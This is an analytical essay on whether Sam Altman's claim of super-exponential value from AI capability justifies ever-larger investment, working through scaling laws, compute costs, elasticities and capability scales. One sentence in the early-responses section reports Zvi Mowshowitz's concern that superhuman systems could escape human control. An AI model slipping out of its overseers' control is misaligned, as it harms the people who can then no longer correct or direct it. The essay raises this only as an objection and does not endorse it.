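# Does the value of AI capability accelerate, and would that justify ever-larger investment?

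## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The companies that build them have multiplied their spending on computing power from one generation to the next, and the models have kept improving. Whether the improvement repays the spending depends on how much each further gain in ability is worth. If each gain is worth less than the one before, a developer that keeps multiplying its budget will eventually lose money on the next model. The spending can keep paying for itself if each gain is worth sufficiently more than the last.

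Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, believes that the gains from AI capability grow very fast. He made the case in a few lines of *Three Observations*, a short essay he published on his personal website on 9 February 2025.

### What Altman wrote

Most of the essay is about the social effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Altman concedes that the term is weakly defined and uses it to mean a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. Three numbered paragraphs near the start cover the economics.

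In the first, Altman writes that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". A logarithm goes up by the same amount each time the underlying number is multiplied by the same factor. On the earthquake magnitude scale, for example, each step up means shaking ten times as large. So a developer who wants one more step of intelligence might have to multiply its resources by ten, and then by ten again for the next step. Altman adds that a developer can apparently spend arbitrary amounts and keep getting predictable gains. He bases this on scaling laws, the formulas that researchers have fitted to the relation between a model's size, its training data and its error rate.

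The second observation is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months, and that lower prices lead to much more use. Altman's example is the price per token (a word or part of a word, the unit developers bill by), which fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. His rule would imply a fall of only about 32-fold over eighteen months.

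Altman then claims that "the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential in nature." Super-exponential growth eventually exceeds any exponential function, so the percentage gain from each equal step keeps rising. He therefore sees "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future".

He supports the first observation with scaling laws and the second with a price comparison, but he offers no data or derivation for the third. The closest he comes to illustrating it is a few paragraphs later, where he asks the reader to imagine a software-engineering agent about as good as a fairly junior colleague, and then a thousand or a million of them. That example increases the number of workers while keeping their ability the same. It may explain why a large amount of AI would be worth a lot of money, but not why each step up in ability should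 be worth more than the previous one.

### The vocabulary

Capability is a plainer word for what Altman calls intelligence, and it means how well an AI system does useful cognitive work. A cook's capability is the range of dishes she can get right, not the number of plates she can send out in an evening. A restaurant can send out more plates by hiring a second cook who is no better than the first.

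Developers pay for computation both when they train a model and when people use it. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to fit a large body of data. Inference compute is the computation used each time someone runs the finished model.

A developer pays for training before selling any output, and pays for inference with each token the model produces. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) uses the standard approximation that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of training text, and inference takes two per parameter for each token of output. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text, training takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations and each token of output takes 200 billion. Training this model therefore takes as much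 computation as producing 30 trillion tokens of output.

Economists also separate total value from marginal value. Total value is what all of something is worth, and marginal value is what one more unit adds. Someone caught in the rain will pay a good price for an umbrella and almost nothing for a second one. Investment decisions depend on marginal value. Even a correct estimate that AI is worth trillions of dollars a year would not be enough for a developer to decide whether to make the next training run ten times larger.

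The last term is elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by one per cent. If a bakery adds one per cent to its oven space and sells half a per cent more bread, the elasticity of its sales to oven space is 0.5. For AI, the relevant measure is the elasticity of value to compute (k), the percentage rise in value when effective compute rises by one per cent. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms and data. Returns increase if k is above 1 and diminish if it is below 1.

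The exponent k helps explain why Altman uses a word as strong as "super-exponential". Suppose that each step of capability requires ten times the compute, as in the illustration above, and that value doubles with each step. Value then grows exponentially, but after three steps it has risen eightfold while compute has risen a thousandfold, so k is about 0.3. Value has to grow tenfold per step for k to reach 1, and faster than that for returns to increase. The requirement is this high because, in the first observation, capability grows only with the logarithm of compute.

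Truly super-exponential growth in value would eventually overtake a cost that grows at any fixed rate, however slowly the growth in value began. But the term "super-exponential" doesn't specify when this would happen, and reaching that point might require more money than any company could raise.

### The argument step by step

Laid out in order, with the steps that Altman leaves implicit, the reasoning runs as follows.

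1. Capability rises by one equal step each time the resources behind a model multiply by a constant factor. (Stated.)
2. The cost of a given level of capability falls about tenfold a year, and use expands as prices fall. (Stated.)
3. Each equal step in capability multiplies socioeconomic value by more than the step before. (Stated.)
4. Developers can turn enough of that value into revenue. (Unstated.)
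5. The revenue arrives in time to pay the bills. (Unstated.)
6. All these relations continue to hold for models larger and costlier than any that exist. (Unstated.)
7. Therefore exponentially increasing investment has no reason to stop in the near future.

The conclusion could be a forecast that investors will keep paying, or a judgement that they would be right to. The forecast can come true for years even if the judgement is false. "Socioeconomic value" also differs from the money that decides whether a company survives. Altman's phrase most naturally means social value, which is what everyone gains or loses in total. A developer repays its lenders out of private value, which is only what the developer earns. A company therefore needs the premise about revenue to accept the argument, while a government that wanted to subsidise computing for the public good does not.

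Altman himself gives a reason to doubt that premise. He suggests that AI may turn out to resemble the transistor, which spread into almost every part of the economy, and remarks that people don't think much about transistor companies because the gains are "very widely distributed". Such a wide distribution is good for the public but discouraging for investors in the companies that make the technology. The second observation also casts doubt on the premise. If the cost of a given level of capability falls tenfold in a year and competition passes the saving on, today's leading model will face rivals at a tenth of its price next year, so its developer has about a year to recover the cost of training it.

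Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, argued that the public offering of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, makes sense only to someone who expects Anthropic alone, and not AI companies in general, to transform the world. He is right that a belief in AI's importance does not by itself justify the price of any one developer. But his claim goes too far, since several firms can each earn a decent return in a fast-growing market.

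Altman writes that the world never changes all at once and that life will go on mostly the same in the short run. He may well be right, but companies that borrow to build data centres have to pay interest in the short run.

Altman writes that the effects on society will be significant "if these three observations continue to hold true", but he doesn't attach that condition to his sentence about investment. It is also much safer to assume that some of the observations will continue to hold than others. Researchers have checked scaling laws over many orders of magnitude, so there is a record to extend. Altman shows no record for the growth of value, so it is hard to know what one would be extrapolating.

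### Early responses

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, replied that the third observation might or might not be correct, partly because it is hard to say what a linear increase in intelligence would be. He argued that the answer depends on the work. Many tasks require only enough intelligence, and in many human jobs a genius would do barely better than any competent person. Other work is worth nothing below some threshold of ability, and above it the returns to skill can rise very steeply. On this view, no single curve relates capability to value. The total depends on how much of the world's work is of each kind and where the thresholds lie. Mowshowitz also objected that Altman treated the arrival of superhuman systems purely as a matter of socioeconomic value and ignored the danger of losing control of them. If that happened, their social value could be negative.

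Hao and Merrill, who build an economic model of a firm that trains language models for profit, write that the claim "does not seem well-defined", though they allow that it might correspond to the relation in their model between a system's quality and what customers will pay for it. Brock similarly argues in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, an essay of December 2026, that "linearly increasing intelligence" means something only on a scale where equal steps represent equal amounts, and that nobody has shown that intelligence has such a scale.

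Yet in Hao and Merrill's model, exponentially growing spending on training can maximise profit even though demand shows diminishing returns to quality, provided that efficiency keeps improving exponentially and training data does not run short. So the case for spending more each year can survive without super-exponential value. It then depends on chips and algorithms improving at a steady rate, and a slowdown there would seriously weaken it.

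### What OpenAI and its rivals said afterwards

Altman returned to the economics of AI several times in 2025 without repeating the word "super-exponential". In June, in *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that the creation of economic value had started a "flywheel" of compounding infrastructure construction. In July, Fortune (2025) quoted him on the falling cost of "each unit of intelligence", which restates the second observation. In September, in *Abundant Intelligence*, he called increasing compute "the literal key to increasing revenue" and set the goal of a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. He suggested that ten gigawatts might let AI find a cure for cancer or tutor every student on earth, and that with too little compute someone would have to choose between them. Unlike the February argument, this one is about having enough compute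 for every use, and it would apply even if models stopped improving once they were good enough for both jobs.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has since made the company's case in more measurable terms. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), she reported that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, a factor of 9.5, while annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion, a factor of ten. The elasticity of revenue to capacity was therefore about 1.02, which means revenue grew roughly in proportion to compute. That is impressive at such speed, but it shows no sign of acceleration.

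Even that reading overstates k. Gigawatts measure electrical power, and chips and algorithms both improved over the period, so effective compute must have grown by more than 9.5 times and the elasticity with respect to it must be lower. The capacity also includes the machines that serve customers, and OpenAI needs more of those when it has more customers. Friar herself describes a loop in which revenue funds the next round of compute, so the two would rise together whichever one caused the other to grow.

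Nine days after that post, Friar spoke of a "mismatch" between AI's abilities and the value companies were capturing from it (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar*). She meant OpenAI's customers, most of whom in her view had barely begun to use what was available. Customers who have not yet found the value are unlikely to pay for it, so the remark bears directly on the unstated premises about revenue and timing.

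By the summer Friar had moved closer to Mowshowitz's view. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) she wrote that more capable models make work more valuable, but also that customers should ask how much intelligence an outcome requires, and that a cheaper model can greatly widen access if it meets the same quality standard. She described the objective as the right capacity at the right time "against credible demand". In September, Friar (2026) added in *The Work Now Within Reach* that OpenAI asks of every investment how much demand it would meet, how soon it would start to pay off and whether it would earn enough to be worth the money. These tests are sensible, and they treat as open what the February 2025 essay took for granted. Friar neither withdraws nor defends Altman's claim in any of these posts.

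Of the other laboratory heads, Dario Amodei of Anthropic came closest to Altman's conclusion, and he reached it slightly earlier. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in late January 2025, he used invented figures to illustrate the point, with a $1 million model solving 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent and a $100 million model 60 per cent. He suggested that another tenfold increase in cost may correspond to the difference between an undergraduate and a PhD. He argued that because a more intelligent system is so valuable, developers that find a cheaper way to train spend the saving, and more, on a smarter model, up to the limit of their finances.

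Amodei doesn't specify how fast value grows, so his claim is easier to defend than Altman's. It requires only that the next step be worth more than it costs. But his evidence is the companies' own behaviour, which shows only what they expect to earn, and they could all be wrong at once.

Anthropic's later case to investors rests instead on using AI to build better AI. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus, identifies "closing the loop" in this way as the core of the business plan and puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A developer in that position may have to keep spending even if customers would pay little extra for the next model, because it needs that model to build the one after.

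## How much capability more spending buys

Altman's first observation relies on scaling laws, which predict a quantity called loss that is not a direct measure of intelligence. A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. It assigns a probability to every possible token, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large sample. If a model always gives the correct token a probability of one half, its loss is 0.69. If that probability is always one in twenty, the loss is 3.0, so a lower loss means better predictions.

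### The scaling laws and their present standing

At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and fitted curves to the results. (Dario Amodei was a co-author.) Given enough data and a model of the right size, the loss followed

L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.050

where C is training compute and C₀ is a constant that depends on the text. Doubling the compute cuts the loss by about 3.4 per cent, wherever the developer starts. The relation held over eight orders of magnitude. It can't hold for ever, because the formula lets the loss fall all the way to zero, and Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve must flatten before then.

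Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the flattening into the formula. From more than 400 models they fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of a perfect predictor. It is above zero because nobody can be sure what word follows "she ordered a". The second term is the added loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the added loss from training on only D tokens. The fit gave E = 1.69, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

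It also implied that developers should enlarge the model and the data in roughly equal proportion, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most of any extra compute for larger models. To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same compute budget as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests.

The published numbers were wrong because the fitting program had stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found this in *Chinchilla Scaling* by reconstructing the data from a chart, and the original team confirmed it. The new fit has a floor of 1.82 and exponents of 0.348 and 0.366.

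*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) still uses the formula as its basic model of training, but the formula has a weaker record outside the range of the experiments. When *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) used it to forecast large runs from small ones, the forecasts got worse as the gap in compute widened. There is also no settled explanation of why the loss follows a power law, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025). Without one, there is little reason to trust the curve far beyond the data, and the claim in *Three Observations* that a developer can spend "arbitrary amounts of money" depends on the curve holding there.

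Many developers now train a smaller model for longer than the formula recommends, because it is cheaper to run once trained.

### What it takes to halve the error

Estimates of the increase in compute needed to halve a model's error range from about 50-fold to a million-fold. Most of the gap comes from differing definitions of error.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes compute C ≈ 6ND. As the compute budget grows, the split between parameters and data that minimizes loss in the Chinchilla formula shrinks both penalties at the same rate. N then grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)), and the loss above the floor falls in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). With the exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues published, αβ/(α+β) is 0.154, so halving the loss above the floor takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 90, times the compute.

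| Fit | What halves | Exponent | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | The whole loss | 0.050 | about 1,000,000 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | The loss above 1.69 | 0.154 | about 90 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | The loss above 1.82 | 0.178 | about 49 times |

On the corrected fit, Chinchilla's own loss is about 1.97, and only 0.16 of that is above the floor, where more compute can reduce it. Forty-nine times the compute would halve the 0.16 and bring the total down to about 1.90, a fall of 4 per cent. No amount of compute could halve the total. The smaller multiples in the table are for halving only the part above the floor, which is much easier than halving the total, so they don't mean that scaling works better than Kaplan and colleagues thought.

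Loss above the floor is probably the right target, though, because users care about wrong answers and the floor measures only how unpredictable text is. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) links loss to mistakes with a simple model. Suppose an answer is T tokens long and the model must get every token right. If the tokens are independent, the chance of a correct answer is e^(−LT), where L is the loss above the floor. When mistakes are rare, their frequency is about L × T, so halving them means halving L, which is how the paper gets its figure of about 90. Real answers aren't strings of independent tokens, and a model can correct itself, so this is only a rough guide.

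If each halving of the error rate counts as one step of capability, capability rises with the logarithm of compute, consistent with Altman's first observation. Each step takes 49 to 90 times as much compute as the last. For the elasticity of value to compute (k) to reach 1, each halving would also have to multiply a model's value by 49 to 90. If each halving only doubled the value, k would be between 0.15 and 0.18.

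### Ord's paradox and the reply

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord uses Kaplan's exponent to argue that AI scales very badly. He defines accuracy as the reciprocal of the loss, so the compute required grows as the twentieth power of accuracy, and doubling accuracy takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times the compute. Computer scientists would rarely call a problem with such a high power tractable. Ord also points out that GPT-3 took about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3, and that in most of life we'd expect 70 times the resources to make a noticeable difference.

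He accepts that progress per year has been impressive, but he attributes it to companies raising their spending so fast, and he calls the smooth curves "a proof of poor but predictable scaling". He leaves Altman's conclusion open, because financial returns might grow much faster than technical measures of quality. If returns also grew faster than the resources invested, that would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can.

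The millionfold figure is the weakest part of the argument, since it depends on halving a modern model's total loss, most of which more compute can't remove. The rest of the argument holds without it, because returns still diminish steeply if each halving of the removable loss takes 49 times the compute.

People often reply by citing broader measures of capability. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI builds from nearly 40 benchmarks, according to its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The statistical method resembles the one examiners use to compare pupils who took different exams. It estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model that together best explain the scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) by Anson Ho and colleagues, which sets out the method, does not assume any particular relation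 between compute and ability, so any relation that appears comes from the data.

Capability rises in close to a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a gain of about 6.5 points each time compute rises by a factor of e (2.72), or about 15 points per tenfold increase. Single benchmarks show a similar pattern. According to Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, rise by about 12 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute once training compute exceeds 10²⁴ operations.

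Ord could accept all of this, because a straight line against the logarithm of compute means that each 15-point gain takes ten times as much compute as the one before. The index does show that the gain from each tenfold increase in compute didn't shrink, at least up to 2024, after which compute figures for leading models become scarce. It doesn't measure whether a point near the top of the scale is worth as much as one near the bottom.

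### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, developers have had two more ways to turn compute into capability. One is reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts problems and software rewards correct answers. The other is to let the model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which uses inference compute. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the capabilities index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason this way.

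OpenAI published two charts with o1, one of those first models, showing its score on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong school pupils. One plots the score against the logarithm of reinforcement learning compute, and the other against the logarithm of inference compute. The compute axes have no numbers, but each covers about a hundredfold range. Ord compared the slopes in *The Scaling Series*. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33 to 66 per cent, about half as much. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 per cent through reinforcement learning would take 100 × 100, or 10,000, times the compute. A later chart for OpenAI's o3 fits this pattern, as the score rose from 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase.

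Ord then estimates, more roughly, that a hundredfold increase in ordinary training, about one GPT generation, gives the same improvement as perhaps a thousandfold increase in inference or a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. Scaling up reinforcement learning was still good value at first, because developers started with so little of it. When it makes up 1 per cent of the training bill, a tenfold increase adds only 9 per cent to the total. Once it costs as much as the rest of training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord judged in October 2025 that the leading developers were close to that point. Most further gains would then have to come from inference, which costs money every time the model is used.

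The arithmetic is right, but the evidence is thin because it comes mostly from one company's charts of one kind of contest. Better training methods could also change the slopes. Capability has kept rising. Cunningham and colleagues put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 16 index points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, a gain of at least ten points a year. Such gains are consistent with Ord's argument if they come from longer reasoning, in which case they add to the developer's running costs as well as its training budget.

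### Where the growth comes from

Training compute for notable models has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. Better chips account for only a small part of that growth. If computation per dollar improves by about 1.37 times a year, using five times as much compute as the year before requires about 3.6 times as much money.

Algorithmic progress is harder to measure. Researchers usually estimate how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach the same capability. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of a threefold yearly reduction for the initial training on text alone, and of 3.5-fold and tenfold yearly reductions for the whole process of building a model. They also report that the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

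Fivefold growth in compute and threefold improvement in algorithms together raise effective compute 15-fold a year. At 15 index points per tenfold increase, that predicts a gain of about 18 points a year, a little above the 15.5 that Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* reports since the start of 2024. The tenfold estimate for algorithms would predict about 25 points, so either that estimate or the 15-point slope is too high. The slope may well be too high, because later models had both more compute and better algorithms, and a simple comparison across models can attribute some of the gain from algorithms to compute.

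On the lower estimate, a developer that froze its training budget would still get about 4.1 times (1.37 × 3) the effective compute each year, worth about 9 points. Raising the budget 3.6-fold would buy about 8 more. Roughly half of the yearly gain therefore comes from spending more, and the investment has to pay for that half.

In practice, the gains from scaling up and from better algorithms are harder to separate. Gundlach and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that algorithmic efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale, so a developer that stopped scaling up would also get less out of new algorithms. This contradicts Ord, who wrote that better algorithms lower the cost of every model by the same factor and leave the poor scaling behaviour unchanged. Finding better algorithms also takes compute. By one estimate, OpenAI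 used only a tenth of its research compute in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments.

### What has become cheaper

Altman's second observation, that the cost of a given level of AI falls tenfold a year, is plausible for training. Better chips cut the cost of training a model to a fixed level by a factor of 1.37 a year, and better algorithms cut it by a factor of 3 to 10. Together, they cut it by a factor of about 4 to 14 a year.

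What users pay also depends on the size of the model, the efficiency of the software that serves it, and competition. Altman's example of a 150-fold fall from GPT-4 to GPT-4o doesn't match OpenAI's list prices. At release, GPT-4o cost about a sixth as much per input token as the original GPT-4, and a fall of around 150-fold fits only GPT-4o mini, a smaller model. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, reports that the prices developers charge for access to their models fell tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, or about 3.3-fold a year. In March 2025, Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed level of benchmark performance had fallen much faster, by 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the benchmark. Tenfold a year is therefore a cautious figure for matching an old test score but may be too high for prices in general. None of these figures shows whether the pace lasted into 2026.

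A customer who always wants the best model doesn't get this saving, because each year's best model is a new product with its own price. And someone who gives a model a long job pays for every token it takes. Ord estimated in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) that the number of tokens models generate per task had grown about 100,000-fold over seven years, or roughly fivefold a year. A threefold yearly fall in the price per token wouldn't make up for that.

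Ord calculated the hourly cost of AI agents from a chart by METR, which measures how long a task they can complete. The chart shows the time horizon each model reaches at different spending limits per task. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Ord divided the spending limit by the horizon to get the hourly cost. The models' lowest hourly costs ranged from 40 cents for xAI's Grok 4 to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Costs were far higher near the longest horizons the models could reach. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour, which Ord calls moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He warns that the chart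 covers few models and that METR had only estimates of the prices for some OpenAI models.

A bigger problem is that Ord divides the spending limit by two hours, when the limit has to be high enough for much longer tasks. The same limit applies to every task, and a model reaches a two-hour horizon partly by succeeding at some tasks that take people four hours or more. METR's records of individual runs suggest much lower costs. GPT-5's successful attempts at tasks of one to two hours cost a median of about $1.29. For recent leading models, successful runs near the time horizon cost around 3 per cent of what a person would charge, and that share hasn't risen from one model to the next. These figures are probably somewhat low, because successful runs tend to be the cheap ones. Even so, they suggest that the cost per task has grown mainly because the tasks have got longer, while the hourly cost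 has stayed far below an engineer's.

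## What "super-exponential" means when intelligence has no natural unit

Capability rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, whether measured by error rates or by the Epoch index. The value of each further gain depends on the curve that relates capability to value, and "super-exponential" describes the shape of that curve. But the shape depends on the scale used to measure capability, and nobody has found a natural scale.

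### The shapes a value curve can take

We can picture capability as a ladder with evenly spaced rungs. Value is concave if each rung adds less than the one below it, as in 10, 18, 24, 28. It is linear if every rung adds the same amount, and convex if each rung adds more than the one below it, as in the squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25. The percentage gain between these squares still shrinks at every rung, from 300% to 125% to 78% to 56%. Value is exponential if the percentage gain stays the same, as in 1, 2, 4, 8, 16.

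Super-exponential value can overtake every exponential only if its percentage gain eventually passes every fixed level. A rising percentage alone isn't enough. If successive rungs multiply value by 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 and so on, approaching 4, the percentage gain always rises, but an exponential that starts at the same value and multiplies by 5 at each rung stays ahead forever. Altman may have meant only this weaker kind of acceleration, which would do little to support his conclusion if each rung costs ten times as much as the last.

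### From capability to resources

*Three Observations* equates intelligence, I, with the logarithm of resources, R. In base 10, raising I by one takes ten times the resources. Substituting log R for I in each curve relates value, V, to resources.

| Value and capability | Value and resources |
|---|---|
| Linear: V = a × I | V = a × log R |
| Exponential: V = c × m^I | V = c × R^k, where k = log m |
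| Super-exponential, for example V = c × 10^(s × I²) | V = c × R^(s × log R) |

If value is linear in capability, each tenfold increase in resources (R) adds the same amount of value. If value is exponential in capability, it is a power of resources whose exponent is the elasticity, k. In the super-exponential case, the exponent grows with R, so value eventually outgrows every fixed power of resources. The elasticity is then 2s × log R, which starts small if s is small and rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in resources.

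Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer's model costs $1 billion and is worth $10 billion over its life. Suppose also that chips and algorithms stay as they are, so ten times the money buys ten times the effective compute. In the linear column, each tenfold increase in spending adds another $10 billion of value. In the last column, successive increases multiply value by 2, 5 and 12.5, so k rises from 0.3 to 0.7 to 1.1. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

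| Spending | Linear | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.2 | Rising k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 20 | 32 | 100 | 158 | 20 |
| 100 | 30 | 100 | 1,000 | 2,512 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 316 | 10,000 | 39,811 | 1,250 |
| Steps that lose money | 10 to 100, and all later ones | 10 to 100, and all later ones | None | None | 10 to 100 only |

The three steps cost an extra $9 billion, $90 billion and $900 billion. With linear value or a k of 0.5, going from $10 billion to $100 billion costs more than it adds. With a rising k, that step adds $80 billion of value for $90 billion of spending, and the step to $1 trillion adds $1,150 billion for $900 billion. So the next model can lose money even when value is super-exponential. A developer that looked only one step ahead would stop at $10 billion and miss the larger gain from the final step.

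The starting value matters too. If the $1 billion model were worth $100 billion, all three steps would pay at a k of 0.5, but a fourth would not. When k is below 1, a higher starting value only postpones the point at which further steps stop paying. At a k of 1.2, the ratio of added value to added cost rises by 58 per cent with each step, so later steps eventually pay even if the starting value is low.

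No such curve can continue indefinitely. At a k of 1.2, the trillion-dollar model would be worth almost $40 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a growth formula can fit well over a limited range and fail beyond it, as an exponential does when it is really the start of an S-curve. Altman's claim is reasonable only if it is read as applying over a limited range, and then the size of that range matters as much as the shape of the curve.

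### Relabelling the scale

Unlike the table, which compares dollars with dollars, Altman's sentence compares value with intelligence, and researchers choose the numbers on an intelligence scale. They can stretch one part of the scale and squeeze another without changing the order of the models, but doing so changes the shape of the curve.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* contains a good example. Its scale puts GPT-4 at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65, which makes two steps of about half a unit. The paper also fits a formula that converts these scores into time horizons:

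time horizon = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

It gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 23 for GPT-4.5 and 180 for GPT-5. The two steps are nearly equal on the capability scale, but in minutes the second is eight times as large as the first. If an employer pays in proportion to the length of the task, the value of AI to that employer is exponential in the capability score but linear in the time horizon, even though the payments are the same.

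We can settle the matter by going back to compute. Within a family of models, the paper finds that capability rises by about 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute. Multiplying 0.168 by 3.69 gives 0.62, so the time horizon grows as compute to the power 0.62, which is the employer's k. For k to reach 1, value would have to grow as the 1.6th power of task length. The estimate is rough because 0.168 is an average over three families of Meta's Llama models, whose separate slopes of 0.12 to 0.20 would put k between 0.44 and 0.74.

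Hao and Merrill use another scale. In their model, quality grows roughly as compute to the power 0.15, and they assume that the price customers will pay rises at most in proportion to quality. A price proportional to quality would be exponential in Altman's unit, rising about 41 per cent with each tenfold increase in compute. A price that grew with the square root of quality would also be exponential in his unit, at a slower rate, even though economists would call that diminishing returns. An economist who assumes diminishing returns and an executive who sees exponential ones may therefore be describing the same customers, though they would still disagree about super-exponential value. Hao and Merrill mention that price could rise more than proportionally with quality, but in their formula it would still be a power of compute, and so only exponential in Altman's unit.

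An exponential curve stays exponential when a scale's zero point moves or its unit changes size, but uneven spacing can change the curve's shape, and spacing is hard to get right. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a capability scale from benchmark scores to study the prices of AI models. Ten benchmarks link the older and newer parts of the scale, and six of them showed signs that their questions had leaked into training data. Removing those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but it changed the estimated price differences. A model one standard deviation more capable cost about 2.7 times as much per token with all ten benchmarks, and about 1.6 times as much without the six. The change was smaller, from 1.75 to 1.5 times, under the treatment of measurement error that Zhu had chosen in advance. People who agree about which model is better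 can therefore still disagree about how much more customers pay for each step up.

Minutes of human work aren't a natural unit of AI capability, because multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. They estimated how difficult each task was for AI and compared this with the time it took people. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and outside that range it rises almost in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

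Altman could reply that his first observation supplies the unit. If intelligence is the logarithm of resources, the third observation means that value outgrows every power of resources. That claim is well defined, and revenue data could in principle test it. But the first observation then becomes a definition, so spending more would raise intelligence automatically, even if the money bought nothing useful. To keep the first observation as an empirical claim, Altman needs an independent scale of intelligence, and the meaning of "super-exponential" then depends on which scale he picks.

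Value as a function of resources doesn't have this problem, because neither the money spent nor the money earned depends on how anyone scores intelligence. The only complication is that a dollar buys more effective compute each year, so comparisons across years have to allow for that.

### Whether a fixed budget catches up

The choice of measure also determines whether heavy spending buys a lasting lead. Fogelson and colleagues compare a developer that multiplies its training budget every year with one that spends the same amount every year. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. On the growth rates they use, effective compute grows about 11.5-fold a year for the first developer and 3.8-fold for the second. After ten years, the first has about 60,000 times as much as the second.

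Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argued in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that the difference in loss between two such developers eventually vanishes. Fogelson and colleagues extend the argument to any measure of performance that changes smoothly with compute and never falls as compute grows. They call a measure "meek" if the gap between the two developers shrinks to zero, and "mighty" if it doesn't.

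Every measure with a ceiling is meek, because both developers' effective compute grows without limit, so both approach the same maximum and the gap between them shrinks toward zero.

For a measure without a ceiling, the gap closes only if the measure rises more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. After t years, the logarithm of compute is roughly t × log 11.5 for the big spender and t × log 3.8 for the other developer, so the first stays about 1.8 times the second. Taking the logarithm again turns this constant ratio into a constant difference of about 0.6 in natural logarithms. A measure that tracks log log C therefore ends up with a constant gap. The gap also persists on any measure that grows faster, and on one that tracks log C it widens every year.

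Very few useful measures grow as slowly as log log C. Increasing C from 10²⁴ to 10⁴⁸ operations raises log log C by only 0.69. So in practice, the big spender keeps its lead on almost any measure that has no upper limit.

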